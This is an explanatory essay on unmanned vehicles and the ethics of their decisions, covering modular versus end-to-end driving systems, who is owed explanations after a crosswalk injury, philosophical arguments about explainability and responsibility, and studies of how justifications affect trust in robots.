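# Morally Acceptable Explanations from Unmanned Vehicles, and Whether a System's Values Can Be Verified

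## How unmanned vehicles decide, and who asks them why

An unmanned vehicle is a car, aircraft or other vehicle that chooses its own manoeuvres with no human driver or pilot in control. This definition excludes remote-controlled drones and cars whose owners must watch the road and be ready to take the wheel. Unmanned vehicles brake, overtake, land and change course among people, and some of those choices put people at risk. If a human driver frightens or hurts someone, that person can ask the driver why. The question is just as reasonable when the vehicle is unmanned, but it is less obvious where an answer would come from. In what follows, an explanation is an account of why the vehicle did what it did, whether or not the reason was a good one. An account that also defends the reason is a justification.

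Driverless cars already carry the public in large numbers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, operates in 15 US cities according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), or 13 operating areas according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to state data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Tesla's robotaxis run without a safety monitor aboard in seven cities in Texas and Florida, most recently Fort Worth, where service began on 2 November, according to *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (IT之家, 2026). Apollo Go, run by the Chinese search company Baidu, has a footprint of 30 cities. That figure seems to include test sites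 such as London, but *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) also describes fully driverless operations in Shenzhen and a commercial service in Dubai that doubled its fleet over the quarter.

### A crosswalk the car cannot fully see

A driverless car is travelling along a city street at the legal limit of 50 km/h. It is approaching a crosswalk, and a parked van hides the near kerb. The car's sensors detect no pedestrian. Its passenger wants to arrive on time, and another car is close behind. The driverless car can slow down or keep its speed.

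Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, give a crosswalk with limited visibility as an example of a routine driving situation with no clearly best choice. Slowing down delays other traffic, but keeping speed could endanger a pedestrian hidden from view.

A rough calculation shows how much the car's speed can matter. Suppose the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, and a child steps out 15 metres ahead. At 30 km/h the car stops in about 9 metres. At 50 km/h it needs about 21, so it hits the child at roughly 32 km/h. Driving the last 40 metres at the lower speed takes about two seconds longer, and on nearly every trip nobody was behind the van.

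Many emergencies are morally simpler than the one at the crosswalk. When another car cuts in too close, everyone involved gains if the driverless car avoids the crash, so Suryana and colleagues call these situations ethically straightforward. United Nations guidelines for such cases compare the vehicle with a model of a "competent and careful" driver. At the crosswalk, protecting one person delays others, and somebody has to decide how much delay is acceptable for that person's safety.

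Much of the ethical writing on driverless cars starts from the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway tram will kill five people unless its driver steers it onto another track, where it will kill one. The puzzle is why steering seems permissible to most people when other ways of sacrificing one person to save five, such as pushing a bystander into the tram's path, do not. Researchers have applied the format to cars that must hit somebody, most famously in the Moral Machine, an online survey.

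For such a case to arise on a real street, a crash must be unavoidable, and the car must have registered at least two possible victims and still have enough control to choose between them. Critics whom Suryana and colleagues cite point out that this is rare. The crosswalk case requires only a parked van. A company also decides how every car that runs its software will handle that case, while human drivers decide one crosswalk at a time. If each of Waymo's 51,000 daily rides in California passed one such crosswalk, and keeping speed added a one-in-a-million chance of hitting someone, the policy would injure an extra person about every three weeks, even though no single trip would look like a dilemma.

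Trolley cases are still somewhat useful because they isolate one principle at a time, which a busy street never does. But everyday decisions partly determine how often a car faces forced choices, since a car that slows for the van will face fewer of them later.

Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles about a commuter's car that comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. A solid double yellow line forbids crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty, and the passenger has a meeting to get to. The experts consistently put safety first, but they were willing to be somewhat flexible about the traffic rule, and they also weighed efficiency, comfort and public acceptance. Interviews with 18 specialists, recruited through the researchers' own networks and by referral, are weak evidence of what the public would accept, but they show that people who know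 these vehicles well see several competing reasons in an ordinary overtaking manoeuvre.

### From sensors to action

The classical design, as Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe it, is a chain of separate modules. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw data, and the car works out its own position by matching those data against a stored map. Then come the four stages that do most of the work:

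- Perception turns the data into objects, with a type, a position and a speed for each, and marks out where the car can drive. At the crosswalk it yields a parked van, a kerb and a patch of pavement that no sensor can reach.
- Prediction forecasts where the other road users will go over the next several seconds. For the patch behind the van, the forecast concerns a person who may not exist.
- Planning produces a path and a speed for the car itself. A common kind of planner compares many candidate paths, adds up penalties for risk, delay and discomfort, and picks the path with the lowest total.
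- Control converts the chosen path into steering, throttle and braking.

An engineer could use the logs of such a car to reconstruct something very like a reason for slowing down. The car detected the van, its prediction module put the chance of someone stepping out at, say, 2 per cent, and the planner used that number to score the slower path as better. The detection and the prediction are factual estimates about the street, and they could be mistaken. The value judgement is in the planner's penalties, which set how many seconds of delay count as much as a given chance of hitting someone. The control stage's records add little, because they show how hard the car braked but not why.

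Even a modular car's decisions can be traced only so far, because its modules often contain learned networks. Someone who reads "parked van" in the log can't tell from that entry why the perception network classified those pixels as a van.

An unmanned aircraft goes through the same stages with different instruments. It fixes its position by satellite navigation and motion sensors, detects other aircraft by camera, radar or the radio signals they transmit, plans a route in three dimensions, and sends commands to its rotors or control surfaces. Its difficult choices differ from a car's, mostly because a car can usually stop when its software is uncertain. A delivery drone with a failing battery has to land somewhere, and its software may have to choose between flying on over houses towards a landing pad and descending immediately into a park where people may be walking.

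### Networks trained end to end

Modular systems have well-known problems. Nobody can write rules for every odd thing that happens on a street. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the connections between modules also cause problems, because engineers may tune perception to a detection score that has little to do with driving well, and the planner may work from a simplified picture that leaves out something the cameras captured.

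The alternative is to train one network on the whole task, from sensor data to steering and speed, so that training adjusts every layer together to reduce driving errors. Nebot and Berrio Perez treat version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, as the turning point. It replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single neural network.

Training commonly has two phases. The network first learns to imitate human drivers by predicting from camera images how they used the wheel and pedals. Engineers then refine it with reinforcement learning, often on simulated rare events, rewarding wider safety margins, smoother driving and fewer human interventions.

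A network of this kind can slow at the crosswalk without anything inside it corresponding to the thought that somebody may be behind the van. Most of what an engineer can say with confidence is about its training, either that drivers in the data tended to slow in scenes like this one or that slowing earned reward in simulation. That partly explains the behaviour, but nearly the same words would fit every manoeuvre the car has ever made. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) identifies this lack of interpretability as a significant challenge for end-to-end systems, though it credits them with being simpler and closer to the way people drive.

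In practice the two designs have converged. The term "end-to-end" now has several meanings, as Guan and colleagues point out, and many systems described that way keep internal structure such as lists of objects or maps of occupied space. They count as end-to-end because engineers train the whole system towards the final driving behaviour. Waymo started from the other design, but its commercial cars now run on a model trained end to end, like those of Tesla and the British company Wayve, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

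How much of such a hybrid a person can read depends on its design, and Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one in some detail. One part of the model fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. Another, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, handles scenes that call for general knowledge. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead, it can prompt the car to take another route even when the lane beside the fire is clear. A decoder then predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own path. The parts exchange much of their information as embeddings, long lists of numbers with no fixed meaning for a human reader. But the model also produces objects, their attributes and the road layout in an explicit form that software can check.

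Waymo has also added a separate layer that tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law and blocks the ones that fail. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) defends this layer by arguing that it is hard to understand how a pure end-to-end system makes its decisions. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, made a similar case against rivals' single-network designs in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo has a commercial interest in the argument, but the point about opacity does not depend on that interest.

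The checking layer blocks any path that would break a limit or risk a collision, and people can read which reason applied. I don't expect that reason to resolve much in the crosswalk case, however.

A speed of 50 km/h is within the limit and no visible person stands in the way, so both options may well pass the layer's checks, and the reason for choosing one over the other lies in the learned part of the system. Waymo describes the layer as partly learned too. A diagram in Waymo's slides also lists text "rationales" within the model. A sentence such as "slowing because the van blocks the view" would be the easiest to read, but being readable does not make it the real cause of the braking.

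### Who asks, and what they want to know

Quite different people have a stake in the car's choice at the crosswalk, and they do not want the same answer.

| Who asks | What they want to know |
|---|---|
| Passengers | Why the car slowed on a road that looked clear, whether something is wrong, and what it will do next |
| Other road users | On foot: whether the car has detected them and will stop. In the car behind: why it is braking |
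| Injured people and their families | Whether the car could have avoided hitting them, what it weighed against their safety, and who will answer for it |
| Operators, who run the fleet | Which component or training data produced the behaviour, and whether other cars will repeat it |
| Investigators | What the vehicle registered, predicted and did, moment by moment, and what a different choice would have changed |
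| Regulators | Whether the policy is safe across the whole fleet, and whether the operator has corrected known faults |

The people who ask for explanations differ in the time they have as much as in what they need to know. A pedestrian at the kerb has perhaps a second and no use for the planner's penalties, while an investigator can spend months on the logs. Operators ask so often that they have begun to automate the process. Waymo, for example, runs a program called the Critic that goes through driving logs and flags poor behaviour. For an aircraft, the list should also include the people underneath, who did not choose to be near it and may not know whose it is.

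In November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get past a highway patrol traffic break. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, and Waymo restricted freeway driving in its other markets. Paoletto reports that the company stressed that the Highway 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions. The department was concerned about such incidents recurring, since similar ones in May had already led to restrictions and corrective actions. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the ban will last until Waymo demonstrates that it has taken effective corrective action, so explaining why three cars misread one closure would not be enough to end it.

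Some of these people need information more than reasons. Transparency is the availability of information about how a system works and what it did. Explainability is a system's capacity to make its decisions understandable to a given audience. An investigator with full access to the logs has a great deal of transparency, but the same logs would not explain the vehicle's decisions to a passenger.

Fairness means that nobody bears more risk or gets worse treatment than others without a good reason. At the crosswalk, fairness concerns how the car balances the passenger's time against the pedestrian's safety, and whether it slows as readily in a poor district as in a rich one. A single trip can't reveal a difference between districts, so an injured person may have no way to discover it alone.

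Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must answer for a decision and can face consequences. In the California case, that body is Waymo, which must satisfy the department before its cars can return to the freeways.

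## The argument that unmanned vehicles owe explanations

California's motor vehicle department can get answers from Waymo because it can keep the company's cars off the freeways. A pedestrian at the crosswalk has no such leverage. The claim that somebody owes her an answer anyway is a moral one, and the main argument for it goes like this:

1. An unmanned vehicle imposes risk on people who did not agree to it.
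2. Whoever imposes such a risk on people owes them reasons that they can assess.
3. The vehicle's makers and operators often cannot supply those reasons without an account from the system.
4. So the system must be able to give one.

The argument has two gaps. Premise 1 is about the vehicle, but premise 2 is about someone with obligations, and a car has none. The company that operates the car does have obligations, so premise 1 should be that an operator imposes risk by running the vehicle. The step to 4 also relies on an unstated premise, that anyone who owes something must keep the means of providing it. This premise seems right, since an employer who owes staff an itemised payslip can't avoid that duty by never recording their hours.

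### Risk without agreement

Passengers have agreed to the ride, though probably not to any particular tradeoff between speed and safety. Pedestrians, cyclists and families whose gardens lie under a drone's route have not agreed to anything.

Human drivers also put strangers at risk without asking. The usual defence is that the public accepts traffic through its laws and benefits from it, and nobody could ask every pedestrian individually. That defence partly covers driverless cars. A permit makes the risk lawful, but it doesn't settle how much a passenger should be delayed to reduce the chance of hitting someone by a given amount. A company's engineers decide that when they set the planner's penalties or choose which behaviour to reward in training. The pedestrian's main complaint is then that somebody else privately decided how large the risk would be.

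An operator who says that its cars lower the risk is harder to answer. Suppose human drivers injure 100 pedestrians a year in some city, and a driverless fleet would injure 40. That is an excellent reason to allow the fleet. But the 40 may include people whom human drivers would not have injured. If there are 15 such people, the fleet has imposed a risk on them that they would not otherwise have faced, and the 60 fewer injuries do not explain what happened to them. Premise 1 still holds, although in such a city it gives people a claim to reasons, not a claim to stop the cars.

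### What an operator owes the people at risk

Premise 2 is easier to dispute. An operator could say that it owes people careful engineering beforehand and compensation afterwards, and nothing else.

Suppose a driverless car breaks a woman's leg at a crosswalk and the company pays her promptly. She still doesn't know whether the car failed to allow for a person behind a van, or allowed for one and gave her safety too little weight. The payment is the same either way, but in the second case her complaint is that the company undervalued her safety. She needs the reasons for the car's conduct to know which complaint she has. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) lists the obligation to justify one's conduct with good reasons as one of three aspects of responsibility that philosophers commonly distinguish, along with liability for one's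 acts and a duty of care for certain tasks.

The explanation must also give reasons that people can judge. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, imagines a parent asking a daughter why she hit her brother. She could truthfully say that she raised her right arm and moved it forward at high velocity, but this wouldn't help the parent. If she says that he took her favourite stuffed animal, she gives a reason the parent can judge. Robbins also imagines a nurse asking why a surgeon left a sponge inside a patient. Saying that she is the best surgeon in the world doesn't answer the question. An operator makes the same mistake if it responds to the woman at the crosswalk by quoting its fleet's crash rate.

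Yet Robbins uses these examples against a general requirement that AI be explicable, arguing that the need for an explanation depends on the decision rather than on who or what makes it. The daughter should explain hitting her brother, but she needn't be able to explain why she suddenly starts dancing. Much useful software also makes decisions that need no explanation. Robbins cites a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It recognises cardiac arrest with 93 per cent accuracy, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and does so about 30 seconds sooner. Robbins would judge such a program on its accuracy, without requiring it to explain its decisions.

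This is a fair criticism of premise 2 as worded, since a small steering correction on an empty road also carries some risk and nobody needs an explanation of it. The premise should cover only decisions that could seriously harm someone. In a vehicle, however, nobody can identify those decisions in advance. Keeping speed past a parked van is harmless on nearly every trip, but on a rare trip it harms someone. If the operator owes an explanation for that trip, the system has to be able to support one for every trip.

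Robbins's second objection is a catch-22. An explanation helps only if a person can check whether the considerations in it are acceptable. But someone who knows which considerations are acceptable could write them into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning. Robbins concludes that people should not use machine learning for decisions that require explanations.

For driving, that advice would bring back the hand-written rules that could not handle real streets. The catch also assumes that anyone able to judge a reason could have listed it in advance, which is often false. Most people would reject "the car slowed less because the district is poor" on hearing it, but few could write a complete rule for how much a car should slow. Even a complete list of acceptable considerations wouldn't tell a programmer how to find a van in a camera image, which is the kind of task learning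 is mostly used for. Robbins's argument is stronger when nobody can evaluate the reason given. If an account of the braking listed 200 weighted features, none of them obviously good or bad, the injured woman would be no better able to judge whether the braking was acceptable.

### What the makers can know

Premise 3 is plainly true of a car that runs on one end-to-end network. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, point out that neither the developer nor the operator of a deep network knows which rules it will apply to an unforeseen situation. Large teams build such systems over years, and people leave, so perhaps no one understands the whole system.

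The premise also holds for a modular car, though in a weaker form. Even the engineer who wrote the planner's penalties needs the car's log to explain why it slowed on a particular occasion, so in this case the "account from the system" may just be that log.

Zerilli and colleagues nevertheless think that many demands for transparency hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. Human decision-makers often don't know why they made a decision, and they invent plausible reasons afterwards. A loan officer may decide within seconds based on the applicant's grooming, then cite income as the reason. A driver who says "I didn't see her" may be equally wrong about what happened in the half-second before the crash, yet nobody asks to examine the driver's brain.

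Zerilli and colleagues' alternative draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which explains behaviour through beliefs and desires and ignores the machinery underneath. For example, saying that Mary stayed in on Saturday because she had overspent and was saving for a house is a better explanation than a catalogue of her neurons. They argue that explanations of a machine's decisions should be of the same kind, and that regulators should not insist on inspecting the machine's insides.

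None of this refutes premise 2, which requires reasons that an ordinary person can assess. Zerilli and colleagues themselves support some legal right to an explanation. Their objection is an argument against banning a safer vehicle because nobody can fully describe its network.

Other philosophers defend the double standard. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants for the sake of argument that machines are as transparent as people, but denies that this settles whether they should meet the same standard. Hill's reason is that people's hidden mental processes are at least stable, similar from person to person, and fairly safe, while those of AI systems vary with their data and goals and change quickly. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also argue that some situations justify asking more of algorithms than of people.

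In traffic, Hill's point is that pedestrians know roughly how human drivers fail. Drivers get tired, look at their phones and forget that someone may be behind the van. A network may fail in response to a pattern that no human would notice. Hill's contrast needs adjusting for fleets, because cars that run the same software are more alike than any two human drivers, and a hidden fault in one car is present in thousands. If anything, that strengthens the case for asking more of these cars than of human drivers.

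Public unease is weaker evidence for a double standard. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues trace the demand for transparent algorithms to people's mistaken belief that they understand human decisions. Hill's argument depends instead on machines being harder to predict than people, which could stop being true once a fleet has a long enough record on the same streets.

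### Trust when the vehicle knows too little

*Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) argues that sound moral principles are not enough when a machine has incomplete information. The argument applies to an operator who might offer a vehicle's good conduct in place of explanations, on the grounds that people can trust a vehicle designed with sound principles.

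Their example is a battery-powered hospital robot that looks after up to three patients in separate rooms. A patient can call it, but the call does not indicate how urgent the task is, because patients would be tempted to mark everything urgent. The robot has to work from probabilities, since the patient may want a glass of water or need resuscitation.

Under its principles, the robot must answer the call if the task is urgent. If the task is not urgent and the battery would not last the trip and the return to the charger, it must recharge. Otherwise it may do either. Baum and colleagues treat such principles as objective, meaning that the facts of the situation determine what the robot ought to do, regardless of the information the robot has. Suppose its battery is low, it estimates a 1 per cent chance of an emergency, and it goes to recharge, but the patient's heart has stopped. The robot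 has done the wrong thing by its own principles, even though the principles themselves are sound.

A nurse watches the robot roll away. A robot with bad principles would have done exactly the same, so she can't tell from its behaviour whether its principles are good. Assurances that the designers chose them carefully don't help her much, because she has just seen what looks like a counterexample. If she knew the robot's 1 per cent estimate and the rule it applied, she could see that it had guessed badly but had not ranked its battery above a life. Baum and colleagues go on to propose a formal model that produces the explanation as a by-product of the decision.

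The crosswalk case has the same structure. A bystander who sees the car keep its speed can't tell whether it estimated the chance of a hidden child at one in 100,000, or estimated it at one in 50 and gave more weight to the passenger's meeting.

Some philosophers would reject the claim that principles are objective. They hold that what an agent ought to do depends on its evidence, so a robot that acts reasonably on a 1 per cent estimate does nothing wrong. The argument does not require principles to be objective, because even if the robot acted rightly, the nurse who watched it abandon a dying patient still needs some way to tell a reasonable mistake from a bad rule.

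A more serious challenge is that people can be right to trust things they can't explain. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) compares opaque military systems with combat dogs. Nobody can extract a dog's reasons, but a handler who has trained with it for years can predict its behaviour very well, including its misbehaviour. Wood can distinguish at least six ways his own dog sniffs, but a description of them would be little use to someone who had never met the dog. An animal psychologist might have a better theory of dogs than Wood does and still be worse at predicting what his dog will do.

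Wood concludes that in military use, predictability within a well-trained team of people and machines matters more than explanation. If a system acts with no human oversight, an explanation during the mission has no value because nobody will read it. If someone is supervising, a bad explanation can do harm. Wood cites an image classifier whose heat maps, meant to show which parts of a picture it relied on, were nearly the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". Commanders might also treat explainability as a formality and neglect training. When the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people, the cause on Wood's account was poor teamwork between crew and system, which a more explainable system would not have addressed.

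This is convincing for handlers. But a pedestrian has not trained with the car, and a family under a drone's route may meet it only once, so they have had no chance to learn how these vehicles behave. Wood also grants that explanations are valuable to designers and to those who investigate a system after it has done something unwanted, which is when injured people start asking for them. The trust argument therefore applies fully to strangers, less to someone who takes the same robotaxi to work every day, and much less to experienced operators.

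### Responsibility and the person who approves

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reach the need for explanations by a different route. Their argument has six steps:

1. When a high-stakes decision wrongs someone, there should be a person who is morally responsible for it, so that blame would be fitting.
2. When a machine decides alone, there is often no such person.
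3. So a human should often make the final decision, with the machine only recommending.
4. A person is morally responsible for a decision only if she is in a position to know what she is doing, under the descriptions that matter.
5. Someone who relies on an unexplained recommendation is often not in that position.
6. So the machine's recommendations must often come with explanations.

The paper supports step 1 with the case of April, a Black woman whom a hiring system ranks last, perhaps because of her race and gender. If nobody is responsible, April is in the same moral position as the victim of a natural disaster. That seems wrong, because people built and used the system that harmed her. Responsibility also gives decision-makers a reason to be careful.

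Step 2 may hold even though the developers are an obvious target for blame. So many people contribute to such a system that it can be impossible to say whose fault an outcome was. A particular bad output may also have been unforeseeable. And the developers may have done nothing to deserve blame, because they built the best system possible, one that outperforms any human overall but still goes wrong in rare cases.

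Step 4 is a standard condition in the philosophy of responsibility. Suppose a woman flips a light switch and, because of a fault she could not have foreseen, electrocutes her neighbour. She is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution, although both descriptions fit the same movement of her hand.

Step 5 is easiest to see when the human and the machine disagree. For example, a remote supervisor might have to approve a landing site for the delivery drone with the failing battery. The software recommends the park, but she would have sent the drone on to the landing pad. The software may have registered a drop in voltage that she can't see, or it may have missed the people on the grass. Without its reasons she can't tell, so whichever site she picks, her choice is arbitrary and she doesn't really know what she is choosing. It doesn't help that she and the software usually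 agree, because a recommendation that she may follow only when it matches her own view is pointless. Baum and colleagues allow an exception when one side has a clearly better track record.

The supervisor needs what Baum and colleagues call a reason explanation, which states the considerations that led to the recommendation, whether or not they were true, and how each counted. She can use it to find the source of the disagreement. The disagreement may be about facts, such as how much charge is left, or about the weight of a consideration, such as how strongly a crowd counts against landing.

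Baum and colleagues acknowledge that this argument has limited reach for a vehicle with nobody at the controls. Emergencies on the road leave too little time for a car to hand over to a human, let alone explain itself first. They accept that if driverless cars prove clearly safer than human drivers, it may be permissible to leave some decisions with nobody responsible for them. They refuse to extend this concession to lethal autonomous weapons.

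The argument still applies to people who decide more slowly, such as the manager who approves the fleet's next software release. As long as nobody could reasonably have known why the cars keep their speed past parked vans, she may not be to blame for the result. Once engineers have traced this behavior to a low penalty for risk, releasing the same software again means knowingly accepting that risk in exchange for speed. An explanation after the first injury can therefore make her responsible for the next one, though not for the first. She can't protect herself by not asking, since people can be to blame for their own ignorance when they had a duty to find out. *Unlocking the Potential of Machine Ethics with Explainability* (Speith, 2024) also counts help in attributing responsibility among the main reasons for making machines explainable.

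### Meaningful human control

Debates about responsibility for autonomous systems often centre on "meaningful human control", a phrase campaigners first applied to lethal weapons. Robbins thinks those who demand explicable AI assume one version of it, in which a person can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule the machine's decisions. Explanations help people exercise that kind of control, but nobody has it over a driverless car halfway through a manoeuvre.

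Robbins also describes a different version, from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, that suits vehicles better. It requires that the system's decisions track human values and that responsibility for the outcomes can be traced back to human beings. Control then consists largely in the system responding to human reasons, and it doesn't require anyone to be at the wheel.

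A car tracks reasons if it would behave differently when the reasons were different. At the crosswalk, the reason to slow is that the van may hide somebody. A car that tracks this reason would keep its speed if the van were gone, and would slow more if there were a school gate beside the van. Another car might slow only for white vans, because most of the vans in its training data were white. If the van at the crosswalk is white, this car behaves correctly, but it is still not under meaningful human control, because it would not slow for a blue van that may also hide somebody.

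Baum, Mantel and colleagues note that defenders of this account think a system can meet both conditions without being explainable. That seems right for tracking, since engineers could change the colour of the van in a simulator and watch what the car does without extracting a reason from it. Tracing is harder, because finding the human choice behind a bad manoeuvre usually means finding out what produced the manoeuvre. In any case, a car can be under meaningful human control and still leave the woman with the broken leg without an answer, so such control can't replace the reasons that premise 2 requires.

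### Whether the vehicle itself must speak

The operator owes the explanation and can have an engineer give it from a log, provided that the log contains what the engineer needs. The conclusion that the system must be able to give an account therefore doesn't require the car itself to talk.

An outside method can sometimes supply information missing from the log. Baum, Mantel and colleagues discuss LIME, a technique that fits a simple model to a complex one's behaviour around a single input. It can show, for instance, that a classifier labelled an animal a wolf because the picture contained snow. Such an explanation is an approximation and may miss the actual cause of the decision.

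It can still make sense to speak of the car's own reasons. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue in *The Reasons of AI Systems* that it is sometimes fitting to explain what an AI system does by citing its practical reasons. The 2022 paper on responsibility defines a system's reason as information that plays a certain role in determining its output, and doesn't require awareness. In that sense the van can be the car's reason for slowing, even though the car owes nobody anything and could not apologise.

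Sometimes the vehicle itself must give the explanation because a person couldn't do so in time. The supervisor with a failing drone has seconds, and no engineer could read the log and write to her before it came down. A passenger whose car has stopped on a dark road also needs to know why immediately. The injured woman can wait a few weeks, and may well prefer to hear from someone at the company with the authority to change how the cars behave.

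## What makes an explanation morally acceptable

Suppose the driverless car kept to 50 km/h as it passed the parked van, and broke the woman's leg when she stepped out. The company can tell her what made the car keep its speed, argue that keeping speed was right, attribute the injury to something outside the company's control, or apologize. Not all of these answers give her a reason she could accept or reject.

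### Causes, justifications, excuses and apologies

A causal explanation gives only the causes of the behaviour, while a justification also names the norm or value the action upheld. The philosopher J. L. Austin drew the usual distinction between justifications and excuses in 1956. Someone who justifies an act accepts responsibility for it but denies that it was wrong, while someone who excuses it admits that it was wrong but denies full responsibility. An apology admits the wrong and accepts the responsibility.

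| Answer | What it concedes | What the company could say |
|---|---|---|
| Causal explanation | Nothing either way | "The software put the chance of someone behind the van at one in 10,000, and at that figure the faster path had the lowest total penalty." |
| Justification | The company chose this, but the choice was right | "Another car was close behind. Braking would have put the people in both cars at risk, and their safety came before that of a pedestrian who was very probably not there." |
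| Excuse | The car should have slowed, but the company was not to blame | "A lorry had thrown mud over the sensors a moment earlier, and the software no longer registered the van." |
| Apology | The car should have slowed, and the company was to blame | "We set the penalty for risk too low. We are sorry, and we have changed it on every car." |

The justification gives the woman more to argue with than the causal explanation does. She can dispute the facts, since the other car may have been 30 metres back. She probably won't dispute the value, because almost everyone thinks the safety of people in cars matters. But she can dispute the ranking, and ask why the car didn't slow gently from further away, which would have endangered no one. The causal explanation contains the same ranking, but only implicitly, in the word "penalty".

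In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, Malle lists justifications, excuses and apologies, but not bare causal explanations, as ways people negotiate moral criticism.

An excuse and a justification also point to different faults. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) separates harm from a robot's misjudgement, such as failing to detect a threat, from harm from a choice, such as taking the faster route over the safer one. The two seem to damage different kinds of trust. The lab study *Would You Trust Me Now?* (Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf) found that integrity failures reduced people's moral trust in a robot more, while competence failures affected their trust in its performance. The woman may doubt that the car works if she hears about mud on the sensors, but she has reason to doubt its makers if she hears that they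 preferred speed.

Apologies also raise the question of who is sorry. *Should Care Robots Answer?* argues that care robots can be sincere in a minimal sense, because their answers can reliably express the processes that guide their actions, but not in the sense that requires moral commitment. A recorded "sorry" from a dashboard can't express moral commitment either, so an apology to the woman should come from the company.

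### Three senses of "acceptable"

An explanation is morally acceptable if the people affected could accept its stated reasons as good enough. But "acceptable" can mean that people do accept the explanation, would accept it if they were well informed, or ought to accept it.

Imagine that a company's cars drive at 50 km/h past parked vans on one street. The company tells residents that slowing down would hold up ambulances, and most of them accept this. A local newspaper then learns from the driving logs that slowing down would add two seconds to each trip, and that the cars pull over for ambulances anyway. Residents who read the article stop accepting the explanation, which they had accepted only because they were badly informed.

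Now suppose the company is candid from the start. It says that slowing down would add two seconds to each passenger's trip and that not slowing down will injure about one extra pedestrian a year. Most of the people who cross there live in a hostel that the other residents want closed. Knowing all this, most residents still accept the explanation and say that saving two seconds is worth the injuries. They ought not to accept it, because saving two seconds could outweigh a broken leg only if people in the hostel counted for less.

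People can also reject a reason they ought to accept. A passenger who misses a train by a few seconds may be furious that the car slowed for a van that turned out to have nobody behind it, but the possibility that somebody was there was a good enough reason to slow down.

Under the definition, what matters is what the people affected *could* accept, and in the candid company's case they include the people in the hostel. A majority of the street can't accept the risk on their behalf. Whether people actually accept a reason is evidence, but never proof, of whether it is good enough. That evidence is better when they know the facts and stand to lose something.

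A sceptic might reply that what people ought to accept is just what they would accept after enough information and reflection. On that view, the residents either haven't reflected properly or have made no mistake. This is a serious position in moral philosophy, but it doesn't let an operator settle the matter with an opinion poll, because a poll measures what people accept now, which even the sceptic distinguishes from what they would accept on reflection.

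A similar gap may exist in public opinion about military drones. According to *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022), the public seems to regard French strikes in Africa as more legitimate than American ones, although both countries use the same type of drone against the same threat, with the same outcomes, including civilian casualties. The article deliberately treats legitimacy as a matter of belief, which researchers can test. The difference in belief may have a good reason, such as who invited the strikes, but the ratings can't show whether it does. A family whose house a missile has hit is owed reasons whichever country launched it.

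An explanation can be acceptable even when the action was wrong. Suppose the delivery drone with the failing battery gives great weight to keeping failing aircraft away from homes, so it comes down in the park and injures a walker. An inquiry concludes that this was the wrong choice even on the information available, because the landing pad was close and roofs would have protected the people under the route. The walker could agree and still accept the stated reason as good enough, since keeping aircraft off houses is a respectable priority that the designers took slightly too far.

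A car can also do the right thing for an unacceptable reason. It should slow at a crosswalk, but if the company's reason is that a collision would cost it more than a delay, few pedestrians could accept that as good enough.

### Whether justifications change people's judgements

The walker disagrees with the choice but accepts the reason. Phillips and Malle (2025) studied roughly this reaction in *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, which reports three experiments with 3,596 people in total. They start from the fact that a robot following one norm must sometimes violate another, so some people will disapprove whatever it does. They found that justifications reduced this disapproval, and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness, more than mere explanations did, even when the robot's choice directly contradicted the participant's own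 moral view.

Their interpretation is that people blame the robot for the particular act while also crediting it with a general competence to make trustworthy decisions. This makes sense at the crosswalk, where a pedestrian who hears about the car close behind may still think the driverless car should have slowed. But she has also learned that its software gives weight to people's safety, which bears on what it will do next time.

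*Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) reports a smaller experiment that supports the same conclusion. Participants rated a robot's answers to questions about its conduct in a shop, and how much they trusted its "ability to obey norms in a principled way". The type of explanation accounted for about 25 per cent of the variance in how intelligible they found the answers and 12 per cent of the variance in trust. However, the gain in trust over one of the two comparison versions was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.060).

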